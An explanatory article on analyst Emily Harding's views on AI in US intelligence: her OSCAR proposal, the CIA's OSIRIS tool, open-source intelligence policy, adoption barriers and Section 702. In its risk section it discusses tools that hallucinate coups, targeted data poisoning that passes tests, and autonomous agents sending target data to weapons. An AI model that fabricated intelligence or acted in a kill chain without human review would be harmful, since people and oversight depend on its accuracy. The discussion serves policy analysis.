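# Emily Harding on AI and the US intelligence community

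## Emily Harding's career and the agencies she writes about

Emily Harding is an American researcher on intelligence and technology and a former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research organisation in Washington, she directs a program on intelligence, national security and technology. Much of her work concerns the US intelligence community (IC), the 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. She thinks artificial intelligence can find important information in more open data than any staff could read in time. She also thinks extreme caution about adopting it is probably more dangerous than accepting some risk while testing it.

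Harding argued for open data in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. She wrote that averting surprise now means uncovering "secrets hidden in plain sight". She warns about caution in *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community*, a written statement to the House intelligence committee. She grants that poisoned data or biased algorithms could distort the agencies' work, but does not accept that as a reason to hold back from testing.

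### Career

Harding began as a leadership analyst at the CIA, according to *Emily Harding*, an older biography from WestExec, a consultancy that listed her as a principal. Leadership analysts study foreign leaders and how they make decisions. After decades of government work, Harding described a similar task for AI in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* (2025). Her example of an "invaluable" system was one that could summarise ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes to show how that leader makes decisions.

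She went on to manage analysts at the CIA, and worked in its Iraq Group while the Islamic State was trying to take over Iraq and Syria. Pulju (2024), in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, gives her title as deputy chief of the group, but CSIS writes in its biographies that she led it. She also served a tour at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, first as executive assistant to a deputy national security adviser and then as director for Iran. There she used intelligence to make policy. After leaving the White House, she joined the team running the first presidential transition led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. According to CSIS (2021), she dealt with both campaigns and briefed the incoming administration on a wide range of intelligence topics.

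Her last government post was deputy staff director of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. She led its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, which took several years and produced a five-volume report praised for its bipartisanship. At a discussion that the CIA's in-house journal hosted in June 2024, she cited the inquiry to show how much open-source material is available. According to Pulju's summary, she said that a 1,000-page report had drawn on a million pages of it. These are round figures (WestExec puts the report at 1,300 pages). At a minute a page, one person working eight hours a day would need more than eight years to read a million pages. The Senate staff could divide the reading and had years to do it, but most intelligence questions have to be answered in far less time.

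Harding joined CSIS in March 2021 as a senior fellow and deputy director of its International Security Program. In January 2022 she published *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*, a proposal for an AI assistant that would read open sources for analysts. She drew on her experience as an analyst to identify flaws in the existing systems, according to *AI Revolution in the Intelligence Community*, a CSIS podcast about the proposal.

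On 24 October 2023 CSIS opened the program she now directs, to study how technology will change intelligence work and to advise Congress, the executive branch and industry. CSIS (2023) described her as having produced, consumed and overseen intelligence. It illustrated the change with the monitoring of activity in the Pacific Ocean, which once took thousands of hours spent on images that were already days old, whereas AI and constellations of small satellites now give real-time alerts of naval movements. Harding said she knew from government how relentless the daily business can be, and she wanted the program to help leaders get ahead of the trends.

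CSIS's program page, *Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program*, still listed Harding as director in November 2026, along with a report she had co-written the month before. Her CSIS staff biography, *Emily Harding*, also lists her as vice president of the think tank's Defense and Security Department.

### Collection and analysis

Several of the agencies specialise in one way of collecting intelligence. The CIA recruits human sources abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals. The National Reconnaissance Office runs the spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies the images, for example to track ships. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) serves the armed forces. Officers call each method an "INT", so human intelligence is HUMINT and signals intelligence is SIGINT.

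An all-source analyst combines what all these agencies have gathered with public information into one assessment that a policymaker can use. Analysts do not collect secret intelligence themselves. Their most demanding reader is the president, who receives a classified digest called the President's Daily Brief. In a 2022 podcast by Janes, a defence intelligence company, Harding recalled telling analysts that they had two or three hours to write an item for the brief on the latest event in some country. She said she could see their faces "go white" because they knew how much they had to read first.

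In those hours the analyst has to find the few reports that bear on the event, judge how each source could know what it claims, compare the accounts, and ask what is missing. The analyst then writes a short judgement that makes clear how confident the agencies are in it. Intelligence officers call the methods and standards for this work tradecraft. Harding thinks training in tradecraft, especially in questioning one's own biases, is what separates a professional from someone who has watched a few videos of a war online. The AI she wants would help most with finding the right reports, and the analyst would still do the judging.

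Harding's account of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows why judging the intelligence matters. Israel had obtained the attack plan at least a year earlier, and months before the attack a young analyst reported that a day-long Hamas exercise matched it. In her CSIS chapter, Harding attributes the failure to interpretation rather than collection, because officials fitted new facts to what they already believed. A faster search tool would have found a plan they already had. Her case for AI is therefore stronger where analysts lack the time to read the evidence than where they have read it and dismissed it.

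Habit also shapes what analysts read and cite. New analysts learn the rule "don't chase CNN", which means the agencies should not repeat more slowly what the press has already reported. Harding thinks this has led them to undervalue open information. One participant in the 2024 discussion said the templates for listing sources in the President's Daily Brief and other products create a subtler bias. The templates encourage analysts to name only a few sources and to favour reports that an agency has formally issued, so analysts tend to cite a couple of secret reports instead of many public ones. In December 2024 ODNI set standards for citing public and commercial data, which Federal News Network called a key step in raising the standing of open sources.

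### Open-source intelligence

CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that answers a specific intelligence need. A newspaper article becomes OSINT only when an officer uses it, alone or with other open material, to answer a question the government has asked. An assessment that also relies on an intercepted phone call is not OSINT, even if most of it came from the press.

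The practice is much older than the internet. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service began supplying the government with foreign press and radio in 1941. During China's Cultural Revolution, when the army wore no insignia of rank, analysts picked out its officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms. The range of material has changed. Defense One's *New Report Offers Glimpse Of How AI Will Remake Spywork* (2022) lists phone metadata (records of calls, without their content), traffic information, readings from public sensors and chat room messages. Few people would look at such data for its own sake, but it becomes valuable once machine learning can search it for patterns.

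Some of this material is free and some is for sale. Commercially available information (CAI) is data that anyone can buy, such as satellite images or phone location records. It can reveal things its makers didn't intend. Harding notes, for example, that sonar built to find fish can reveal the movements of submarines. She also quotes a panel of ODNI advisers who found that CAI covers nearly everyone and includes personal details that governments could once have obtained only by targeting a person, if at all.

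Harding's favourite example of what outsiders can do with such data is the investigation into the poisoning of the Russian dissident Alexey Navalny in August 2020. Researchers at Bellingcat, an independent group of investigators, identified the men responsible by comparing phone metadata and flight records with Navalny's memory of his travels. One agent had switched on his phone on the night of the poisoning, and it connected to a tower just north of Navalny's hotel. Because the phone data was leaked, the case is borderline under the official definition of OSINT. The boundary is unclear in general, and none of the speakers at the 2024 discussion, including Harding, said where OSINT ends and other unclassified work, such as ordinary internet research, begins.

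Jason Barrett, then ODNI's executive for OSINT, told the same meeting that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 per cent of US intelligence requirements. Brad Ahlskog, who directed the DIA's open-source centre, suggested as much as 80 per cent. Both men were responsible for open-source work and wanted more money for it, so their figures are best read as informed estimates from interested parties. Harding does not think OSINT can replace secret collection, but she would have analysts turn to open sources first.

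Several agencies share responsibility for OSINT. The director of the CIA manages it for the whole community and delegates the daily work to the head of the Open Source Enterprise (OSE), a CIA unit that leads a committee with members from every agency. ODNI has a coordinator with limited power to give orders, and the DIA leads for the military. In her CSIS commentary *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, Harding explains that the agencies had their own small open-source teams, with their own customers, before ODNI existed. One result of this division is that several agencies may pay for the same data. At the 2024 discussion she nevertheless argued for strengthening the current arrangement under OSE, because setting up a new open-source agency would be disruptive and would add to an already sprawling community.

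### The high side and the low side

Intelligence officers use both classified computer systems, which they call the "high side", and unclassified ones, the "low side". The high side holds secret reports and is open only to people with security clearances. Moving secrets safely takes special networks, printers, safes and even bags for carrying paper by hand. In her CSIS commentary, Harding describes these measures as effective but expensive and slow. She considers them unnecessary for OSINT, which officials without a clearance could read if the agencies had a separate way to send it to them.

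The divide matters for AI because the analyst's secret reports are on the high side, while most open data and commercial software are on the low side. The agencies have tried copying open data onto classified networks, which Harding considers slow, costly and limited. She would rather leave the data on the low side and run the AI tools there. The agencies could then try new software where a failure does less harm, and move the best of it to the high side after stricter tests. An all-source analyst would still have to combine open data with secret reports, since open data alone seldom settles a question that also has secret evidence.

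### Oversight by Congress

Secret agencies pose a problem for a democracy because voters cannot judge their work. In the United States, each house of Congress has an intelligence committee whose members and staff may see classified work and examine it on the public's behalf. Harding traces both committees to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s into abuses by the agencies. Committee staff draft legislation and monitor the agencies' activities. As a staff member, Harding monitored all 18 agencies.

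The committees also question officials and experts at hearings. In March 2026, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA, FBI and DIA appeared before the Senate committee. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major theme of that year's threat assessment. In July, former officials told the House committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

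Harding wants the oversight committees to push the agencies as well as restrain them. Her 2024 statement is largely a list of questions members could use to press agency leaders to adopt technology faster.

### Main works on AI and intelligence, 2022–2026

- January 2022: *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*, on an AI assistant for reading open sources, with funding from Amazon Web Services, a seller of cloud computing.
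- April 2023: *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War*, on the technologies, AI among them, that she considers decisive in competition between states.
- 2024: *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, on the first open-source strategy for the whole intelligence community.
- 2024: *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community*, her statement to the House committee on new technology and the risks of adopting it.
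- September 2025: *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, on what open data and AI do to spying, with lessons from Ukraine and Israel.
- January 2026: *The Global Leadership Reset*, a podcast episode on AI and alliances.
- January 2026: testimony to Congress on using US cyber capabilities to deter and disrupt foreign activity against the country.

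## OSCAR: an AI assistant for reading open sources

Harding published her design for an AI reading assistant in January 2022, in *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*. OSCAR, short for "open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting", was a hypothetical system she modelled on JARVIS, the virtual assistant in the Iron Man films that knows what its owner needs and when. She told Janes that a friendly name made the idea less scary. According to Defense One, the report drew on interviews with former senior officials and with specialists in intelligence and cloud computing.

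### Three developments behind the proposal

Harding's argument starts with the growth of open data. In her article for The Cipher Brief, she imagines analysts finding a Russian operative's page on the social network VKontakte and a tourist's photos of the same person visiting a cathedral, "though decidedly not on vacation". Companies such as Planet and Maxar now photograph the earth from orbit, which only rich states used to be able to do.

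Cloud computing gave the agencies somewhere to put all this material. A cloud provider rents out storage and processing power in its own data centres, and customers can rent more as their needs grow. Harding wanted the agencies to use an unclassified cloud, partly because it can run commercial software without the long security approval that classified networks require. She also argued in her report that such a cloud can be more secure than a classified network, because more people are watching it for intrusions.

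An incident in November 2026 bears on that claim. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reported that the CIA and ODNI had discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open sources. His source said the exposure was limited and the hackers had not reached classified networks. A person quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, said the disruption was already over. Keeping open data apart from secrets therefore seems to have limited the damage. But Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that anyone who can see what analysts search for learns US priorities and blind spots. Harding considered this danger in 2022 and answered that some priorities are obvious anyway and that agencies can disguise their searches. Starks does not name the system or say who hosted it, so the breach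 does not show whether a commercial cloud is safer than a network the agencies run themselves.

The case for the cloud also needs careful reading because Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, funded the report. Sean Roche, who had joined the company after a long career in intelligence, contributed to it. Harding likes his comparison of the cloud with an airliner: people will board a Boeing 737 flown by a stranger because they trust the aircraft and the pilot's training. The comparison explains why a customer might trust an expert provider, but it isn't evidence of how often clouds fail. CSIS disclosed the funding, which doesn't make the proposal wrong. But the main recommendation would bring the funder business, so it needs support from people who don't sell cloud services.

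The third development was machine learning, without which the agencies would only be storing more than they could read. In 2022 Harding pointed to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which could sort emails and suggest changes to grammar, and wrote that machines could read, see, write and think "in limited ways". Her account is now dated, since ChatGPT came out ten months after her report.

### From raw data to a brief for the president

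OSCAR would take in satellite images, news articles, social media posts and commercial data such as phone metadata, and software would sort them. An image-recognition program learns from labelled examples to label new pictures, and Harding suggests training one to spot Chinese naval vessels in drone footage of the South China Sea. Other programs would process articles and reports. The results would go into a structured database, where every item has labels that a computer can search. For example, a harbour photo might be labelled with a date, a place and a type of ship, so that an analyst could search for every sighting of that type in a month. Analysts could choose the categories themselves or let the software find them.

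OSCAR would give the analyst a summary. Harding told Janes about two companies whose products came close to this in 2022. One product could reduce a mass of text to its key points and write a short article from them. The other searched for patterns across data in several formats and summarised what it found. Someone new to a subject might read two weeks of information as a 20-page paper in half an hour, instead of spending two hours or even a week on the originals. Harding expected the text to supply only "the bones", not to be perfect or insightful. She thought products already on sale could provide 80 per cent of what OSCAR needed, though she hadn't measured this.

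Suppose soldiers surround a presidential palace at dawn, and an analyst has three hours to write an item for the President's Daily Brief. Two hours of reading would leave one hour for everything else, but a summary that cut the reading to half an hour would leave two and a half.

The analyst would need much of that time for checking. OSCAR might report that ten witnesses saw tanks, when nine of them had repeated a rumour that the tenth started. An old video might pass for a new one. The analyst would have to open the most important originals, find out where each account came from, and ask what was missing, such as any sign that other army units had moved. Then the analyst would compare the public reports with secret ones on the high side, which OSCAR could not see. Only then could the analyst write a judgement and say how confident the agencies were in it.

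### The estimate of 364 hours

Harding wrote that a system like OSCAR could save an analyst up to 364 hours a year "by some estimates". That is seven hours a week, or 17.5 per cent of a 2,080-hour working year.

The figure almost certainly comes from the consultancy Deloitte. *The future of intelligence analysis*, a 2019 Deloitte paper by Mitchell, Mariani and colleagues, gives the same number in nearly the same words. The team calculated it from a model rather than timing analysts at work. They began with US Department of Labor data on the tasks that make up each occupation. Very few intelligence analysts had answered the department's survey, so the team added data from similar jobs, such as police investigator. They then roughly estimated the effort each task takes and used an algorithm from Deloitte's earlier research to score how easily a machine could do it. Tasks that call for creativity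 or dealing with people scored low.

The model covers the analyst's whole job, including planning, presenting results and administration. OSCAR would have handled only open sources, so it could have delivered just part of the saving. The estimate also assumes that an agency has adopted AI throughout its work. Deloitte advises intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in their adopting new technology.

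The published method includes no mention of subtracting the time analysts would spend checking the AI's output. But elsewhere in the article, Mitchell and colleagues expect checking to become a continuous new task, because foreign governments may try to fool the software, and they warn that AI could take up more time than it frees. Their example is electronic health records, which were supposed to reduce the workload in medicine but made doctors spend longer documenting each visit. Seven hours a week is 84 minutes per working day, so an analyst who spent that long checking summaries would save no time.

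Faster reading may not get a report finished much sooner either. An analyst can get results from a machine in seconds and still wait hours or days for comments from other agencies, source checks or approval, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. Mitchell and colleagues think the main benefit is in how analysts use the time they gain. In their model, analysts could spend up to 39 per cent more time advising decision-makers. The 364 hours are best read as an optimistic figure for a much wider set of tools than OSCAR.

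### OSIRIS, the tool the CIA built

The CIA soon built a similar tool, OSIRIS. In September 2023 Randy Nixon, the director of the OSE, described a chatbot for all 18 agencies that would summarise and cite open sources, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. OSIRIS reached its first operational stage that year, and by May 2024 thousands of analysts were using it.

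OSIRIS is built around a large language model, a type of AI that learns from huge amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, explains in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) that other AI tools first help to sort, translate and transcribe the material. The language model then summarises it, and analysts can question the chatbot, for instance to test an assumption or explore another explanation. She stresses that OSIRIS does not produce analysis of its own.

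The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, that summaries were the most important use. He compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", who may prompt a new idea but also makes things up. Analysts still had to explain the data they cited and how they had reached their conclusions. Mulchandani called OSIRIS "an absolute home run", though he oversaw the project.

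Within two years of Harding's report, OSIRIS was doing the main job she had given OSCAR. It went further by letting analysts hold a conversation with it, whereas the products she described in 2022 mainly wrote summaries. It is less clear how much of her plan for images it fulfilled. Mulchandani said that the CIA used other AI tools for foreign-language material, including video. Neither he nor Ewbank gave a figure for the time OSIRIS saved, so their accounts do not confirm the estimate of 364 hours.

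By 2026 the CIA's plans went beyond OSCAR. In April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgements, edit their text and compare it with tradecraft standards. He also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) does not mention OSIRIS, so the coworkers may be a separate project rather than its successor.

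Ellis promised that the AI would not "do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgements are an assessment's main conclusions, and Harding's 2022 design left those to the analyst. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft conclusion may look less hard for a different one. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that analysts with a lot of data could come to trust AI too readily. They suggested, as a possible remedy, using AI to test the assumptions behind a human draft, which is closer to the second part of Ellis's plan.

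### Who should run open-source work

Someone also has to buy the data for a tool like OSIRIS, set standards and train its users. At the June 2024 discussion, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence asked four former officials to argue before an audience of practitioners for different ways of organising this work. The Center told them to argue forcefully, so Pulju's summary may make their views look further apart than they are.

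| Proposal | How it would work | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the existing programs (Emily Harding) | The OSE leads, and each agency keeps its own open-source team | Little disruption, and agencies can fit the work to their own users | The OSE could not stop agencies from diverting open-source money |
| Create a new agency (William Usher) | 2,000 to 3,000 people and at least $1 billion; it buys and shares data for everyone | Open sources get their own budget and equal standing with secret collection | It would take long to set up and could duplicate other agencies' work |
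| Form a public-private consortium (Kristin Wood) | A non-profit with perhaps $20 million finds data and tools, checks sources and negotiates prices | It keeps up with a fast-moving industry and buys only what the agencies need | It may be too small to change much |
| Outsource (Sam Gordy) | Companies do nearly all the collection and analysis | Companies have lower staff and security costs and can expand quickly in a crisis | Profits could cancel out the savings, and the government would lose its own experts |

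Gordy had a direct interest in his proposal, since he was president of the US business of Janes, which sells open-source intelligence.

Harding and Usher disagreed most about what gives an official power. Harding said rank and symbols matter more in Washington than formal control of budgets. She would make the OSE a directorate, so that its head would report directly to the CIA director and rank equally with the heads of operations and analysis. Usher wanted one agency to control most of the money and to approve other agencies' open-source work. Gordy also thought the leader needed formal authority to move resources.

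Recent budgets support Usher's side of this argument. Jason Barrett of ODNI called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for open-source funding, and Nixon said that budgets had been falling even as the amount of information exploded. Both acknowledged that some spending might be hidden under other headings. A higher rank would give the head of the OSE a stronger position in budget meetings, but the other directorates would still compete for the same money. Harding replied that a new agency would be no more likely to get enough money or authority. Everyone at the meeting thought a larger total budget was unlikely, so any of the plans would probably have to take funds from secret collection, but nobody made a serious proposal about what to cut.

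Harding could also object that a separate agency would mean yet another reorganisation. ODNI opened an Open Source Center in 2005, after the 9/11 Commission called for agencies to combine open and secret information better. The centre moved into the CIA's digital directorate in 2015 and became the OSE, according to *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. The paper still calls for a separate agency, whose supporters think open-source work will always come second inside an organisation devoted to secrets. But the OSE built OSIRIS and shared it with all 18 agencies under the existing arrangement, which weakens the claim that only a new agency could deliver such a tool.

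Outsourcing and the consortium both depend on buying more cheaply or more selectively. Nixon and Brad Ahlskog of the DIA were sceptical because they already could not afford all the commercial data that agencies wanted, and earlier attempts to cut prices by buying centrally had achieved little. Under outsourcing, the government might have to pay for public information that it now collects itself. Wood's plan would at least be cheap to try, and it could run alongside any of the others.

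### The open-source strategy and a practitioner's objection

The agencies' own plan, ODNI's *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, came out in March 2024 and kept the existing arrangement. Its aims are to buy and share data together, coordinate what the agencies collect, develop new tools, and train staff to common standards.

In her CSIS commentary, Harding judged that the strategy got the basics right, although the public version gave little detail. She approved of its plan for a central data catalogue with standard labels. At present each contractor may organise data in its own way, and the resulting systems often cannot exchange it. An assistant like OSCAR would have trouble searching data held this way. Harding called the work of structuring data "boring, expensive, and totally necessary", and urged Congress to examine the costs carefully and then fund it.

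Amelia Favere, who spent 15 years at the OSE and its predecessor, observes in *Debating Open Source* (2024) that few of the prominent people publicly calling for change have worked as open-source officers. She thinks they concentrate on technology and organisation charts and miss the questions that her colleagues argued about every day. Those colleagues debated how much staff must select and organise the data before other analysts can use it, and what form it should arrive in so that they have it just when they need it. They also debated how experts can spot gaps in a huge collection, and whether open-source officers should mainly be data analysts or experts in a country's language, media and history.

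The objection applies partly to Harding. As a former all-source analyst, she knew what a reader with three hours to spare needs, but running the collection that supplies that reader is a different job. She writes that OSCAR would sort material into categories, but doesn't say who would check those categories or notice that an important local newspaper was missing. Ewbank's description of OSIRIS as building on "decades of human expertise and curated data" suggests that such work matters. Nixon made a related point at the roundtable, saying that much of the most useful public information still comes from print, television and radio, and that people take it for granted because the agencies have always received it free.

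Favere calls AI "genuinely promising", but she thinks that few people understand it and that something so dazzling should be treated with scepticism. She even sees senior leaders' failure to settle the question as healthy, because nobody has yet explained the need clearly enough to justify the expense and disruption. But her remedy is close to Harding's. She wants the heads of open-source work to press for a decision now, because she doubts that half measures will achieve much.

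## Obstacles to adoption, and the risks she would accept

Harding thought in 2022 that most of the technology for OSCAR, her proposed AI reading assistant, was already on sale. She told Janes that culture, security rules and purchasing kept it out of the agencies.

Harding had asked experts from universities, technology companies and government which problem mattered most. Most chose the last option on her survey, "an amorphous culture problem" that none of the other answers fully captured. She later called including it a "key mistake". An agency can't tell from such a broad answer what to fix, and some of the experts who chose it might otherwise have named security or purchasing. But the result led her to ask what people meant by culture, and she distinguished officers' demand for new tools from their agencies' policies.

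### Culture, security and purchasing

Harding traces the weak demand to deadlines. Officers spend each day answering that day's questions and have no time to experiment. Analysts who have never tried a tool don't ask for it, so leaders feel little pressure to change the policies that keep it out.

At the 2024 discussion that Pulju summarised, Harding suggested that a senior champion should publicise open-source successes and that "rock star" open-source officers should work in other parts of the community. In her statement to the House intelligence committee that year, she also proposed that recruits could start unclassified work during the months they spend waiting for a security clearance, learn basic data science, and take those skills to the classified side. This is the most practical of her ideas, because it trains people before they face deadlines. The others might make open-source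 work more respected, but they don't give busy analysts any more time.

One of the Janes podcast's hosts, who had worked at the DIA, put more of the blame on a "frozen middle" of managers who are good at their jobs and have always done them one way. He thought analysts would change their habits only if a tool improved their own work and their bosses rewarded them for using it.

Harding thinks security officers are well-meaning professionals whose careers benefit when they say no. They worry about commercial clouds because somebody else runs them. She wants these officers to spend time with their counterparts in industry to learn how companies protect data. She also wants agency leaders to accept some risk openly, for instance by telling staff that if fewer than 20 per cent of their projects fail, they aren't trying hard enough. This would give some protection to an officer who approved a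 tool that later failed.

Harry Kemsley, the president of Janes, agreed with her but thought technology companies had earned some of the distrust because they had often promised him more than they delivered. His co-host considered security the biggest hurdle. Agencies have different rules for approving systems, and he thought ODNI would have to make those rules consistent.

Harding criticizes agencies for listing the features they want in software instead of describing the result they need. A request for proposals might specify 30 features, which can rule out a product already on sale that would do most of the job, unless its maker spends perhaps millions adapting it in the hope of winning the contract. Cloud companies must also pass a government security review called FedRAMP, which Harding said in 2022 would be "extremely rapid" if it took 18 months. Her evidence came partly from companies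 that wanted government business, and every one she asked named contracting as the main impediment. These companies had an interest in looser rules, but an 18-month wait would be a serious problem for any buyer of fast-changing software.

### The procedure she proposed to Congress

Harding's House statement takes the form of questions for agency leaders. Together, her recommendations amount to a procedure for adopting a new tool:

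1. **Test it on the low side.** Only tools that prove useful there go on to the stricter tests for the high side.
2. **Give companies a place to work.** The government releases a cleaned data set for training AI and opens a restricted "sandbox", a closed environment where vetted companies can demonstrate their products. US companies get access by default, and a security officer who objects has to show why.
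3. **Let a senior official overrule a refusal.** An appeal would probably end with the agency's deputy director or the department's deputy secretary, who weighs the danger against the mission.
4. **Buy the 80 per cent solution unless the mission needs more.** Software for officers with physical impairments can come off the shelf. A system that tracks officers' cover identities and pays them without exposing them has to meet every requirement.

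The second step reverses the usual burden of proof, which is a weakness with AI because a security officer may suspect that a model will misbehave on certain inputs but be unable to find them. Under Harding's rule the company would still get in, so the sandbox would have to be secure enough to contain a bad product. The third step has a similar problem. A deputy director answers for the agency's results and may be as inclined to approve a product as a security officer is to reject it, though Congress would at least know whom to question afterwards.

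### Her argument for accepting risk

Harding's reasoning rests on three premises:

- No new technology is ever completely safe.
- Refusal carries risk too, because it can keep out helpful tools along with harmful ones.
- Extreme caution is probably more dangerous than accepting some risk in testing.

She concludes that agencies should go ahead with tests and that their leaders should say which risks they are accepting.

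The first two premises are hard to dispute. Harding supports the third mainly by contrasting the agencies' willingness to send officers into danger and break into foreign networks with their timidity about buying software or changing how they analyse intelligence. But a failed operation usually does its damage in one place, whereas a faulty summarising tool could repeat the same mistake in all 18 agencies, and analysts who might have corrected one another would share it. She also contrasts extreme caution with limited risk, which leaves out the harder choice between moderate caution and moderate speed. Her argument supports testing a tool much more than it supports relying on it afterwards.

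### The failures she warns about

In her 2025 chapter for CSIS, Harding describes several ways AI could go badly wrong, including a system that "hallucinates preparations for a coup", which she calls exceedingly dangerous. A language model hallucinates when it presents something it made up as fact. Low-side tests would catch a tool that did this often, because testers could compare its summaries with the public originals, but they could easily miss a rare error. If a tool made something up once in every 1,000 summaries, a trial of 100 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. The agency would then depend on analysts to check the sources, so it matters that Harding wants systems to show them.

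Data poisoning means planting false or skewed data so that an AI system trained on it or given it produces wrong results. Testers might notice a crude attempt, but a careful attacker would aim for errors on one subject, such as a particular missile unit, and the tool would pass the tests if nobody asked about that subject. An adversary can also plant material most easily in open data. Harding's procedure would therefore catch careful poisoning only if someone checked where the data came from. That job would probably fall to the security staff whose objections a deputy director could overrule.

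Harding expects many intelligence services to train AI on artificially generated, or synthetic, data because they have too little classified data. She calls this "inherently dangerous", since errors grow and the variety of real life disappears. A program trained on artificial pictures of missile launchers in clear weather might miss a real launcher under snow. Testers could discover this by trying the program on real pictures that its developers had never used. For secret subjects, they would usually have to run these tests on classified networks, and the agency would need to have set aside enough real examples. Harding adds that an attack on a large synthetic data set could have widespread effects.

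Her most serious warning is about agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal. She expects that within five years of the chapter (by about 2030), such a system will be able to direct sensors, receive an answer, work out how it changes the situation and send new target data to a weapon without a human in the loop. She predicts this without recommending it, and warns that bias and bad data could "poison the entire kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

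Small errors add up along such a chain. If each of those four steps were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would be right only 81 per cent of the time. Her procedure would probably not catch this failure, because low-side tests could not reproduce secret sensors or enemy attempts to deceive them, and no analyst would check the result before the weapon received it. By her own rule, such a system would need the 100 per cent solution, but neither the statement nor the chapter sets out what tests it should pass or whether a person should approve each strike.

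### Oversight and Section 702

Harding describes oversight by law and by the congressional committees as indirect accountability, since voters cannot see the agencies' secret work. She thinks agencies should explain their processes to the public even when the results stay secret. She points to Edward Snowden's theft of an estimated one million pages from the NSA in 2013. In her account, the documents revealed some facts but also fed misconceptions that the agencies could do little to correct.

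She applies this view to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. From 2008 the law let the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from US companies and without a separate court order for each target. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the government collects that message too. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collection for an American's communications.

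In CSIS's *Section 702*, written as Congress faced a deadline of 30 April 2026, Harding argues that the government should not need a warrant to search information it already lawfully holds. She compares this to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The special court that oversees this surveillance has agreed four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. She also thinks a warrant requirement would be impractical. If a known terrorist in Syria emailed someone in California, the email alone would not be enough evidence of a crime to get a warrant, so the FBI could not look for the rest of the exchange.

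The FBI ran 7,413 of these searches in 2025, and about 2,000 returned any results, according to an estimate by Glenn Gerstell that Harding cites. She compares this modest number with the program's value. The government had reported that Section 702 supported 60 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, though that figure doesn't show how many couldn't have been written without it.

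The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania objects that the government makes thousands of these searches a year without a warrant, in a program meant for foreigners. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wants the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' communications. The law is also less settled than Harding suggests. In 2019, in United States v. Hasbajrami, a federal appeals court treated such searches as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment but left open whether they need a warrant. In December 2024 a district court found that they generally do. Harding's tax comparison is weak too, because taxpayers know the government has their returns, while people who email a friend abroad don't expect it to have their messages.

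Harding was more open about her own side's weaknesses in an earlier CSIS article, *Lawmakers Will Need to Own the Consequences of Letting Section 702 Lapse*. She acknowledged that the FBI had at times broken its rules, in some cases because software searched the Section 702 databases by default. She admitted that supporters trust their former colleagues and so tend to treat mistakes as exceptions. The FBI then required agents to opt in to each search and record a factual reason for it. A 2024 law added approval by a lawyer or supervisor, audits of every search, and a ban on searches for purely criminal purposes. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, judged the reforms successful, which supports Harding's request to evaluate them before adding more.

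Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026. The surveillance could continue because the court had already approved it through March 2027, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) pointed out. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to publish the court's order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), it had apparently not done so by 22 June, so voters still couldn't read the order.

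### Data about Americans

At the 2024 discussion, Harding called Americans' privacy a "third rail" with Congress that the agencies should not touch. Kristin Wood, a former CIA officer, disagreed. She argued that to compete with China and fight spying and trafficking across borders, the agencies need commercial data that includes information about Americans. Companies and even US adversaries can already get this data. Wood thought the need justified amending the National Security Act of 1947, and perhaps creating a domestic intelligence agency.

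Harding defends Section 702, but that program differs from bulk purchases of data. Congress authorised it, a court reviews it, and each search of foreign communications begins with a particular target, whereas a bulk purchase of phone location records can cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Her rule would still be hard to follow. An AI tool that reads such records will take in Americans' data unless someone removes it first, which requires the agency to work out who is American. Harding objects to identifying every American in the Section 702 data, because finding their names and addresses would invade their privacy more than the original search did.

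### Adoption in 2026

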